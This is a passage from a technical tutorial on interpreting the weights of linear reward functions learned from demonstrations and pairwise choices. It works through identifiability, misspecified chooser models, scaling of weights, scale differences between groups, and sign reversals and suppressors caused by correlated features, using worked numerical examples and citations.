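This holds when no combination of features, other than one that is zero everywhere, is a shaping change or a mixture of shaping changes and constraint costs. In the 36-cell grid without constraints, Ξ has rank 36, so five linearly independent features pass if the combined matrix has rank 41. The two kitchen features fail, as does any list that can add up to the same constant everywhere, such as one indicator for each type of terrain, because adding a constant is a form of shaping. Passing the test makes the reward unique, but the weights are unique only if the features are also linearly independent, which T, N and S are not.

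A second demonstrator can help if they have the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. At a discount factor of 0.5, a bonus of 4.5 no longer cancels a penalty of 5 on the next step, so the kitchen weights would change that person's behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for two demonstrators, using one matrix that combines both environments and the features. With n states and d linearly independent features, a rank of 2n + d is enough to recover the reward exactly. If the features can add up to a constant, the required rank is 2n + d − 1, and the reward is determined only up to an added constant.

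Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward. For example, a driver cannot affect the rain, so the weight on a feature such as "it is raining" adds the same expected amount to every plan and has no influence on the driving. They warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors, which matters when an analyst has to estimate how the environment responds to actions.

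Limits on what the demonstrator was allowed to do can also distort the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions worth 0 and 2. Without restrictions, the demonstrator would take the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps it at 75 per cent. The demonstrator would stop at the cap for any difference in reward above about 1.1, so an analyst who does not know about the rule infers a difference of about 1.1 instead of 2. In the clinic, a legal limit on South's share of capacity could make officials appear to value South patients less than they do.

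### The assumed model of the chooser

Every check so far depends on an assumption about how people turn a reward into a choice. If that assumption is wrong, the data can determine a weight precisely and still give it the wrong sign.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two assumptions about how people choose between short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. In the paper's example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape.

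Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 50 for a crash. The speeding car gets no penalty during its clip, so its sum is 0, while the car that scrapes the wall has a sum of −1. But the speeding car started safe and ended about to crash, so its regret is 50. The other car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is 0. Most people would presumably choose the scrape. If the analyst assumes they were comparing sums, each such choice raises the estimated weight on scraping, and enough of them make it positive.

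Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. They also show that choices based on summed reward can fail to do so when people make no errors, when trajectories from the same state can differ in length, or when each clip contains only one step. In a grid-world task, the regret model better predicted real people's choices and produced rewards that led to policies better matched to people's interests. The regret model requires people to recognise good decisions, which is a strong assumption where they lack expertise. The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, so a designer can avoid the problem by showing complete trajectories from a common start.

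Uneven attention can distort a fit even when people's judgements are correct on average. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Some differences are easier to notice than others, so people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. The majority is right in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. If each item has its own indicator feature, the fitted scores are the weights. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward from attention and from default tendencies, such as a habit of choosing the first option shown. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards reproduces the same choice probabilities.

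One sign of this problem in the data is that the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.0 in this example, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to zero. Xing tested for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the cycles were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per language model accounts for the votes exactly. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and differences between voters or prompts could also have caused it.

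An assumption about how much a planner discounts the future can make the planner appear to favor one group. Suppose a planner serves 8 North patients this year when the same money would serve 10 South patients next year. An analyst who assumes that the planner treats both years alike concludes that the planner values a North patient at least 1.25 times as much as a South patient. But if the planner discounts next year by a factor of 0.7, the 10 South patients count as 7, and equal weights explain the decision.

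Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural research finds that people often depart from both assumptions. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, while a more accurate model reduced them.

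Learning the reward and the model of the chooser together from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. Someone who tries to maximise a reward behaves exactly like someone who tries to minimise its negative, so reversing both the assumed aim and the sign of every weight explains the data equally well. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out degenerate solutions. An analyst therefore needs an outside assumption about how people choose before even the signs of the weights mean anything.

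## Put the weights on a scale on which they can be compared

Even when the data determine a weight precisely, its size alone does not show how much its feature matters. Suppose the clinic model includes patients' travel distance, with a fitted weight of −0.002 per metre. If the planners record the same distances in kilometres, the weight becomes −2 per kilometre, but every plan's score stays the same. Compared with a weight of −0.5 per hour of waiting, the distance weight looks negligible in metres and dominant in kilometres.

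Much of the literature on this problem comes from discrete choice experiments, in which researchers ask people to choose between described alternatives and fit weights to their choices. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* reports one on lifestyle programmes, where out-of-pocket cost (per €100) was the most important attribute, followed by expected weight loss (per 10 kg). If that ranking compares the weights themselves, stating cost per €10 instead would divide its weight by ten and could change the order.

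### Multiply each weight by an amount of its feature

Multiplying a weight by an amount of its feature gives a quantity of reward, so the feature's unit cancels out. The amount can be the feature's standard deviation, its range, or the typical difference between the two options in a pair. Dividing the feature by the same amount before the fit gives the same result if the fit has no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the two methods give different results, because a feature with small numerical values needs a large weight and the penalty shrinks that weight more.

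In this invented example, officials compared pairs of plans, and both plans in a pair were for the same clinic.

| | Share of patients seen the same day | Number of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation over all plans | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Lowest and highest value | 0.60 and 0.90 | 1 and 4 |
| Weight × range | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of feature differences | 0.02 | 1 |
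| Weight × spread of differences | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weight times the standard deviation measures how much the feature makes the reward vary across all the plans. The weight times the range gives the most that the feature could change the reward. The weight times the spread of differences measures how much the feature typically contributed to a choice between two plans. The same-day share matters more on the first two measures, but the number of doctors contributed three times as much to the choices, because the share hardly differed between two plans for the same clinic. If officials had compared plans drawn at random, the spread of differences would have been √2 times the standard deviation for both features, so using either one would have ranked the features the same way.

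The range depends on the two most extreme plans, so a single plan with 12 doctors would raise the figure for doctors from 0.9 to 3.3. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoid this by setting the ranges in advance. They train language models to choose on behalf of fictional characters, for example between hotels that differ in room size, noise and three other attributes. Each character has hidden weights, which the researchers apply to the attributes after dividing them by their ranges. A weight therefore gives the value of moving from the bottom of the range to the top, and a reader can compare the weight on square feet with the weight on decibels.

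*Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a study in eight European countries, also compares attributes by the full swing from worst level to best. It divides the weight on each attribute's best level by the sum of the best-level weights. If three attributes had best-level weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, they would have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the importance.

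*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) fits a linear reward to recordings of drivers at roundabouts and divides each feature by its maximum in the data. This works for features that can fall close to zero, such as the paper's averages of squared acceleration. It would give the same-day share a weight of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, although the share never varied by more than 0.3.

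The main objection to standardised weights is that they change with the sample even when nobody's preferences do. If the number of doctors has a standard deviation of 0.9 in one region and 2.7 in another, a weight of 0.3 per doctor becomes a standardised weight of 0.27 in the first region and 0.81 in the second. A doctor is worth 0.3 in both, so the difference doesn't mean that officials in the second region care three times as much about doctors. It means that staffing accounts for more of the variation in reward there, because a standardised weight describes a set of decisions as well as the people who made them. To compare the people, an analyst should use the original units or divide the feature by the same amount in both regions. To forecast which features will drive an agent's decisions, the analyst should use the spread among the options the agent will face.

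Wu and colleagues found that the ratio of the weight on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to the weight on longitudinal acceleration was 0.363 for drivers on their own and 0.007 for drivers merging with other traffic. They conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk while interacting. But if they divided each feature by its maximum within each situation, a smaller maximum for jerk in the merging data would lower the second ratio without any change in what drivers want.

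### Exchange rates between features

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which gives the amount of one feature that offsets a unit of another. To find it, set the total change in reward to zero:

w1·Δf1 + w2·Δf2 = 0, so Δf2 = −(w1/w2)·Δf1

With R = 0.8·N + 1.0·S, one more North patient offsets the loss of 0.8 South patients. In the pandemic example, the weights were −1 per stage of lockdown severity and −2 per critical case per thousand people. One more stage is therefore worth accepting if it prevents more than 0.5 critical cases per thousand.

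An exchange rate is often the most useful number to show a domain expert. An epidemiologist has no basis for judging whether −2 is a reasonable weight, but can say whether preventing half a critical case per thousand justifies another stage of lockdown. The rate does not depend on the overall scale of the reward or on the spread of the features, and changing units only changes how it is expressed. Shi and Knox's question about paying 4 dollars to save 10 minutes is directly about such a rate.

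When one of the features is money, economists call the exchange rate willingness to pay. The lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* describe it as generally a ratio of two weights, with the weight on income in the denominator. A small error in the denominator can change the ratio a lot. If an hour saved has a weight of 0.5 and a dollar spent has a weight of −0.05, an hour is worth 10 dollars. But if the plausible values for the dollar's weight run from −0.09 to −0.01, an hour could be worth anywhere from about 5.60 to 50 dollars. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because the uncertainty in the cost weight leaves some possibility that its true value is arbitrarily close to zero. It is therefore safer to divide by a weight that is clearly different from zero and to show the expert a range.

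Exchange rates are also unreliable when the two features are strongly correlated in the data. A feature computed by a neural network may have no unit that an expert would recognise.

A further problem is that when people weigh cost differently, the ratio of their average weights can differ from their average exchange rate. Suppose two people both give a feature a weight of 1, but their weights on a dollar of cost are −0.5 and −0.1. The first would pay 2 dollars for a unit of the feature and the second would pay 10, so the average is 6 dollars, but dividing the average weights gives 1/0.3, or about 3.33 dollars. *logitr* (2022), which presents a software package for choice models, compares dividing the fitted weights with fitting the exchange rates directly. For choices between yoghurt brands, the two methods gave almost identical results when the model gave everybody the same price weight.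 According to the paper, the results could differ substantially if the price weight varied from person to person.

### Strength of preference and consistency of choice

The logistic fit has a scale problem of its own, which remains even when all the features have sensible units. Because scaling the rewards and the noise together changes no choice probability, the fit simply assumes that the random error in people's choices has a scale of 1. If the true scale is σ, preference weights w come out of the fit as w/σ, as *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows. A fitted weight is thus a product:

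fitted weight = preference weight × consistency of the choices, where consistency = 1/σ

Suppose a fit gives one group of officials the weights (2.0, 1.0) and another group (1.0, 0.5). Both groups would exchange one unit of the first feature for two units of the second. When two options differ by one unit of the first feature, the first group picks the better one 88 per cent of the time and the second group 73 per cent. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether the second group cares half as much about both features or has the same preferences as the first group and twice as much noise in its choices. In the second case, its error variance would be four times as large, because the formula in *The Multinomial Logit Model* makes that variance proportional to 1 over the square of the consistency.

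Fits to demonstrations have the same problem. Wu and colleagues use a formula that includes a number for how close drivers come to perfect optimisation, and set that number to 1. If merging drivers were less consistent, all of their fitted weights would shrink. Dividing every weight by the one for longitudinal acceleration cancels this effect, but every figure then depends on that one weight. If drivers cared twice as much about acceleration while merging, all the other figures would halve. The ratio also hides the sign, because acceleration appears as +1 although its original weight was presumably negative.

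Atkinson and colleagues rescale the fitted weights so that the largest has a size of 100. Both groups of officials would then get (100, 50), which is correct for comparing their trade-offs. But a language model that chose almost at random would also get a weight of 100 on some attribute.

Some apparent inconsistency comes from features missing from the model. Suppose officials value Saturday opening at 2 and free parking at 2. In every pair, only one clinic opens on Saturday and only one has free parking, and these are the same clinic in half the pairs. Officials pick the Saturday clinic 98 per cent of the time when it has free parking and 50 per cent when the other clinic does, which averages 74 per cent. A model without parking gives Saturday opening a weight of about 1.05, the log-odds of 74 per cent. Adding parking raises that weight to 2, even though parking is unrelated to Saturday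 opening.

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, warned sociologists that because of this effect they cannot straightforwardly compare logistic weights between groups, samples or time points, or between models with different variables. Buis (2015), in a talk titled *Logistic regression*, replied that such comparisons are often legitimate. Buis says the criticism treats the model as a measure of a hidden propensity whose scale comes from fixing the error variance. Someone who only wants to predict choices doesn't need that propensity. If nobody knows about the parking, 74 per cent is the right prediction and 1.05 is the right weight. The problem returns when a reader takes 1.05 to measure how much officials value Saturday opening.

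### How to compare two groups

If two groups differ only in consistency, each weight in one group is the same multiple of the corresponding weight in the other. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, describe the standard way to test this:

1. Fit separate weights for each group.
2. Fit one set of weights to both groups together, and test whether the fit is significantly worse.
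3. If it is, fit one set of weights again, but let a single scale factor multiply all the weights of the second group.
4. If this fit is not significantly worse than the separate fits, the data are compatible with equal preferences and unequal consistency.

Passing the test does not prove that the preferences are equal. Davis and colleagues showed this with simulated choices from two groups of 5,000 people. Group B chose with nearly twice as much noise as group A and did not care about the first two features at all.

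| Feature | True weight, A | Fitted weight, A | True weight, B | Fitted weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |
| X2 | −0.5 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |
| X3 | 2 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.14 |
| X4 | −2 | −0.41 | −1 | −0.13 |

The test rejected identical weights for the two groups but accepted a shared set with group B's weights multiplied by 0.32 (p = 0.9995). This scaling gives group B a weight of 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.04 on X1, and the data were too noisy to distinguish 0.04 from the true value of zero. Yet the groups trade off X1 and X3 differently. Someone in group A would give up one unit of X3 for more than four units of X1, but someone in group B would not give it up for any amount of X1.

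A scale factor close to zero calls for particular caution because it shrinks any set of weights to almost nothing. In data from 318 people who chose between conservation packages, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 whose choices looked random. The test still accepted the hypothesis of equal preferences, with a scale factor of about 0.00000002. They recommend reporting the scale factor and the rescaled weights for every group, so that readers can see which weights are indistinguishable from zero in the less consistent group.

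The same people can also answer one kind of question more consistently than another. Davis and colleagues analysed a survey in which 52 Chilean fishers picked the most and the least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The weights estimated from the "least important" answers were about 0.37 times those from the "most important" ones. An analyst who fits rankings, ratings and pairwise choices together may therefore need a separate scale factor for each.

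Scale can also differ between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes comes from some people choosing more randomly than others, which scales all of a person's weights up or down together. According to Davis and colleagues, Hess and Rose warned in 2012 that differences in scale may be indistinguishable from differences in preference even when a model includes both.

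Many studies that compare groups do not check whether the groups differ in scale. *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 278 such studies in health. Only 18 per cent discussed differences in scale, and 7 per cent used a formal method to account for them between groups. Of the studies that tested for such differences, 65 per cent found them, though researchers may be more likely to test where they already suspect a problem. The differences need not be widespread. *Patient preferences do matter*, a study of breast cancer patients in six European countries, tested each country's scale against Poland's and found that only Ireland's differed significantly.

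## Work out what correlated features have done to signs and sizes

Features in preference data are often correlated. For example, longer answers tend to be more detailed, so someone who always picks the more detailed of two answers will usually pick the longer one. The fit divides the credit between the two features, and it can give a negative weight to a feature that people usually choose more of.

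### The two-feature case

The arithmetic is simplest for a least-squares fit, which chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in random order. An analyst records +1 when they pick the first answer and −1 when they pick the second, and divides each feature difference by its standard deviation. Three correlations then determine both weights:

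- c1, between the difference in detail and the choice
- c2, between the difference in length and the choice
- r, between the difference in detail and the difference in length

The correlations c1 and c2 each measure how strongly a single feature is associated with being preferred, without accounting for the other features.

At the best weights, the errors have no correlation left with either feature, because otherwise a change to that feature's weight would reduce them. This gives two equations:

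c1 = w1 + r·w2

c2 = w2 + r·w1

Solving them gives the weights:

w1 = (c1 − r·c2) / (1 − r²)

w2 = (c2 − r·c1) / (1 − r²)

Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give the same formulas for any outcome and any two standardised features. For an invented case, take c1 = 0.6, c2 = 0.5 and r = 0.9:

w1 = (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5) / 0.19 = 0.15 / 0.19 = 0.79

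w2 = (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6) / 0.19 = −0.04 / 0.19 = −0.21

The annotators prefer longer answers overall, since c2 is positive, yet length has a negative weight. The weight means only that the shorter of two equally detailed answers tends to win. On average, an answer that is one standard deviation longer is also 0.9 standard deviations more detailed, so its reward is higher by −0.21 + 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.50, which is c2.

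An agent that optimises this reward can change length and detail separately, even though they usually varied together in the training data. Padding an answer by one standard deviation of length, without adding detail, lowers its score by 0.21. Adding one standard deviation of detail, along with the 0.9 standard deviations of length that usually accompany it, raises the score by 0.79 − 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.60.

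### When the sign flips

The weight on length is negative when c2 is less than r·c1, the association that length would have if the choices depended only on detail. In the example, r·c1 is 0.54 but the actual association, c2, is 0.50. Longer answers are therefore chosen slightly less often than their detail would predict, and the fit accounts for this with a negative weight.

With c1 and c2 fixed at 0.6 and 0.5, the flip happens once r exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83:

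| Correlation of detail and length | Weight on detail | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.95 | 1.28 | −0.72 |

The same thing happens in real data. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) reports the correlations for a body fat data set. Body fat has a correlation of 0.62 with body weight and 0.82 with abdomen size, and the correlation between body weight and abdomen size is 0.87. A fit with these two features would give abdomen size a weight of 1.15 and body weight a weight of −0.38. Heavier people have more fat on average, but at a given abdomen size the heavier person probably has more muscle or is taller.

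Knaeble and Chan (2018), in *Odds are the sign is right*, prove that the condition also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, as long as the fit uses least squares. Nickerson and Brown describe a case of this kind from medicine. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78 per cent of cases and a keyhole procedure in 83 per cent, but open surgery did better on both large stones (73 per cent against 69) and small stones (93 against 87). It looked worse overall because surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, where both treatments fail more often.

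In the patient counts, the correlation is −0.057 between open surgery and success, −0.523 between open surgery and having a small stone, and 0.204 between a small stone and success. If only stone size mattered, open surgery would have a correlation of −0.523 × 0.204 = −0.107 with success. The actual correlation of −0.057 is less negative, so a fit that includes stone size gives open surgery a positive weight of about 0.07.

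Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a comparison reverses in every subgroup, as it does here. Knaeble and Chan cite a calculation that about one in sixty randomly generated tables of three yes-or-no variables shows it. They also simulated such tables to test how well the least-squares condition predicts a reversal in the average difference within subgroups. The average reversed in about 75 per cent of the tables that met the condition and kept its sign in about 98 per cent of those that didn't. The condition and the average can disagree because the linear fit assumes that the difference is the same in every subgroup.

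### The sign in a logistic fit

Most rewards learned from choices use a logistic fit, and the formulas above do not give its weights. But there is an equivalent test for the sign:

1. Fit the reward with detail alone.
2. Add up how much longer the chosen answers were than the rejected ones.
3. Add up how much longer the detail-only model predicts the chosen answers to be.
4. If the actual total is smaller than the predicted one, the fit with both features gives length a negative weight.

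The test works because the quality of a logistic fit has a single peak. If the fit improves as the weight on length moves away from zero in one direction, the best weight lies in that direction.

The sizes change because logistic weights are in log-odds. Suppose the standardised feature differences are normally distributed around (0.6, 0.5) when annotators pick the first answer and around (−0.6, −0.5) when they pick the second, with the same spread in both cases. The logistic weights are then 2.5 for detail and −0.67 for length, in the same ratio as 0.79 and −0.21. If the data are distributed differently, the ratio can change.

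### Removing or adding a feature

If the designers remove length from the model, the weight on detail falls from 0.79 to 0.60, although nobody's preferences have changed. The first weight is the value of extra detail at a fixed length, while the second also includes the effect of the extra length that usually accompanies it. If they remove detail instead, the weight on length goes from −0.21 to +0.50.

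Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing between these models, because the correlation between reward and choice is 0.61 with both features and 0.60 with detail alone. Length is almost unnecessary if the reward is meant to rank answers like those in the training data. But length matters a great deal if an agent can pad its answers, because the detail-only reward has no penalty for padding.

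Hu and Yang trace the study of such reversals to Leamer, who in 1975 gave a condition based on t-statistics (each weight divided by its standard error). In a least-squares fit, removing one feature can reverse the sign of another only if the removed feature has the larger t-statistic, ignoring signs. With 1,000 pairs, the t-statistic is about 13.7 for detail and about −3.7 for length, so removing detail could reverse the sign of length, but removing length cannot reverse the sign of detail. The condition is useful for longer feature lists because an analyst can apply it to the printed results without refitting.

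Adding a feature can also reverse the sign of an existing feature's weight. Hu and Yang picture the outcome and the features as arrows, where a smaller angle between two arrows means a higher correlation. If all the arrows lie in one plane and the new feature's arrow falls between the old feature's and the outcome's, the old feature's weight becomes negative, because it has to offset an overshoot along the new arrow. In the example, detail lies between length and the part of the choices that the two features can explain.

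They prove that, whenever the fit is imperfect, adding the right variable can produce any pattern of signs on the existing features. Someone with enough candidate variables can usually find one that works. In their simulations, two features both had positive true effects, and a search went through columns of random numbers for one that would make the first weight negative and keep the second positive. With 20 cases, true effects of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1 between the two features, about 2 per cent of the columns did this. A search through a million columns succeeded in 94.5 per cent of the runs that started with the correct signs. With a correlation of 0.9, about 6 per cent of the columns worked. The share fell as the number of cases grew, to 0.75 per cent with 30 cases and a correlation of 0.1.

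Hu and Yang are concerned with deliberate manipulation, but the same thing can happen unintentionally when designers try many feature lists and keep the one whose weights look sensible. A reader should therefore find out whether the designers fixed the list before they saw the weights.

### Real negative signs and sampling noise

So far the example has treated the three correlations as exact. An analyst with a limited number of pairs has to estimate them, and correlated features make the resulting weights less precise. For n pairs, the variance of either weight is about

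(1 − R²) / (n · (1 − r²))

where R² is the share of the variance in the choices that the fit explains, 0.37 in the example. The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor. At r = 0.9 it is 5.3, so the variance is 5.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated and the fit explained the same share of the choices.

With 100 pairs, the standard error of the weight on length is about 0.18, so the estimate would be positive in roughly one sample in eight, even though the true value is −0.21. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.06 and a positive estimate is very unlikely, so in this case more data confirms the negative sign.

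Noise can also make a positive weight come out negative. At r = 0.8 the true weight on length is +0.06, and the standard error of its estimate with 100 pairs is 0.13, so about a third of samples would give a negative weight. In Hu and Yang's simulations with 20 cases and true effects of 0.2, the initial fit got both signs right in 73 per cent of runs when the features' correlation was 0.1, but in only 40 per cent when it was 0.9.

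By a common rule of thumb, a variance inflation factor above 10 indicates severe collinearity. The factor is only 5.3 in the detail-and-length example and about 4.1 for body weight and abdomen, yet each pair has a reversed sign. The rule is about how precisely the weights are estimated, so a factor below 10 does not guarantee that a weight has the same sign as its single-feature association.

Collecting more pairs also does not correct systematic errors, which correlated features magnify. Suppose some annotators skim the answers and pick the longer one out of habit, which raises c2 from 0.50 to 0.55. The weight on length then becomes (0.55 − 0.54)/0.19 = +0.05, and the weight on detail falls to 0.55. The 0.05 increase in c2 has moved the weight on length by 0.26 and changed its sign. More pairs from the same annotators would only make the estimate of +0.05 more precise.

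### How penalties share or concentrate the weight

When two features carry exactly the same information, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and a penalty on large weights determines which one results. If the features are imperfectly correlated, one set of weights fits best, and the penalty moves the result away from it.

The effect of a squared penalty is easiest to see in the sum and the difference of the two weights. Without a penalty,

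w1 + w2 = (c1 + c2) / (1 + r) = 1.1 / 1.9 = 0.58

w1 − w2 = (c1 − c2) / (1 − r) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0

The two associations differ by only 0.1, but the fit divides this difference by 0.1, so the weights differ by 1.0. A squared penalty of strength α adds α/2 times the sum of the squared weights to half the average squared error, which adds α to both denominators. With α = 0.1, the sum of the weights falls only from 0.58 to 0.55, but their difference halves from 1.0 to 0.5, and the weight on length becomes slightly positive.

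By contrast, a penalty on absolute weights (the lasso) shrinks the weight on length as the penalty gets stronger. The weight reaches zero at a strength of about 0.02 and stays there, and all the remaining weight goes to detail.

| Fit | Detail | Length | Correlation of reward with choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.61 |
| Squared penalty, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Squared penalty, 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
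| Absolute penalty, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |

The same annotators therefore seem to dislike length, like it a little or not mind it, depending on a setting that a report on the model may not mention. The first, second and fourth fits predict choices almost equally well. As the squared penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the single-feature associations, so the fit gradually stops measuring the effect of length at fixed detail. A positive weight under a strong penalty is therefore not evidence against that negative effect.

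The lasso's choice of which feature to keep can also be unstable. Hu and Yang ran it repeatedly on the body-fat data, each time choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest). Different random splits of the same data led the lasso to select different features. It rarely selected body weight, despite its correlation of 0.62 with body fat, because several other measurements carry much of the same information. Hu and Yang also cite a 2014 study by Nan and Yang in which deleting 5 per cent of the observations changed the lasso's selection by more than 15 terms on average.

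### Suppressors

A feature can have no association with the choices at all and still get a large weight. Suppose an automatic grader scores answers for helpfulness but adds a point for every bullet point. Call true helpfulness h and the number of bullet points b, and suppose that they are unrelated and that annotators care only about h. The model has two features:

- x1 = h + b, the grader's score
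- x2 = b, the number of bullet points

The reward 1·x1 − 1·x2 equals h, so it represents the annotators' preferences perfectly. The weight of −1 on bullet points removes the grader's error. One more bullet point raises both x1 and x2 by 1, so the reward doesn't change, which matches the annotators' indifference. A feature that works this way is called a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses a model of this form, with a signal and a "distractor", to show how people can misread explanations of machine-learning models.

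Changes to the other features can turn such a correction into a real penalty. If someone repairs the grader so that x1 = h but keeps the old weights, the reward becomes h − b. An agent would then avoid bullet points, even though no annotator objected to them.

Nickerson and Brown treat suppression as one of several things that can happen when two features are correlated. In every row below, c1 = 0.44 and r = 0.60, and only the second feature's association changes.

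| c2 | w1 | w2 | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | Negative suppression |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 | Classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | Reciprocal suppression |

They describe redundancy, in which both weights shrink but keep their signs, as the most common case. The detail-and-length example is a case of negative suppression, and the bullet points are a classical suppressor. In reciprocal suppression, both weights grow and keep their signs. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) discusses adult blood pressure, which has a weak negative correlation with birth weight. If heavy babies tend to become heavy adults, and heavy adults tend to have high blood pressure, adding adult weight to the model makes the coefficient on birth weight more negative.

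A suppressor's weight can be as large as that of the feature it corrects. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features that have correlated noise, only one of which is informative. The best weight on the uninformative feature is −c·s1/s2 times the weight on the informative one, where c is the correlation of the noise and s1 and s2 are its standard deviations in the informative and uninformative features. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The paper also gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model gives age a weight to subtract the part of blood pressure due to age.

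Popular explanation tools have the same problem. Haufe and colleagues list methods, including Shapley values and LIME, that can assign importance to suppressors, and for linear models several gradient-based methods return the weights themselves. They point out that the same weights would have a completely different meaning if the features were independent, so an analyst who knows only the weights cannot recognise a suppressor. A sizeable weight on a feature with a single-feature association near zero suggests a suppressor, and a later check recovers these associations from the weights and the data.

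### Many correlated features

The two-feature formulas still apply to longer lists if the analyst first removes from the choices and both features everything the remaining features can predict. The relevant correlations are then those between the leftovers, and these correlations are much harder to guess. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) states the general condition for a reversal in terms of how much variance the features explain. The variance inflation factor also extends to longer lists if r² is replaced by the share of a feature's variance that all the others together predict.

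In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what correlation does to fits with dozens of features. One fit predicted the temperature below which a material conducts without resistance, using data on 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features. Most of the features were summary statistics of the elements in each material, such as the mean and the geometric mean of their atomic masses. The other fit predicted how far a particle would move, using 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid. Its 60 features were averages of six properties of each particle's surroundings over ten distances.

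They fitted each model to 500 resampled data sets with 10 cases per feature, and again with 200 cases per feature. In the smaller samples, the typical variation in a weight was often as large as the weight. In the larger samples, this variation shrank a lot, but the average weights hardly changed, and neighbouring features still had large weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass have weights of opposite sign, although their associations with the target have the same sign. The superconductivity model explained 73.8 per cent of the variance in its training data and 73.5 per cent in new data, so overfitting does not explain these weights.

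The weights oscillate because the fit divides by a small number, as in the detail-and-length example. When neighbouring features are nearly identical, their sum varies a lot in the data and their difference varies very little, so the fit magnifies any small mismatch between their associations. The resulting difference between the weights hardly affects prediction. In the two-feature example, raising both weights by 0.1 from their best values adds 0.038 to the average squared error, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 adds only 0.002. With many features, the combinations that vary least tend to alternate in sign from one neighbour to the next, so the weights do too.

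A large weight can therefore belong to a feature that adds almost no information beyond what the other features provide. In the superconductivity data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model, but its variance inflation factor was about 10,000, which means that the other features predict all but about 0.01 per cent of its variance.

In an earlier study of glass, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) described each particle's surroundings with 276 features. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the true values in both training and test data, but the signs of neighbouring weights kept alternating. They measured the overlap between features by the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance among the independent combinations of the standardised features.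 Values above 1,000 usually indicate trouble, and here it was about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. For detail and length it is only 1.9/0.1 = 19, so a sign can flip even when the condition number is far below 1,000.

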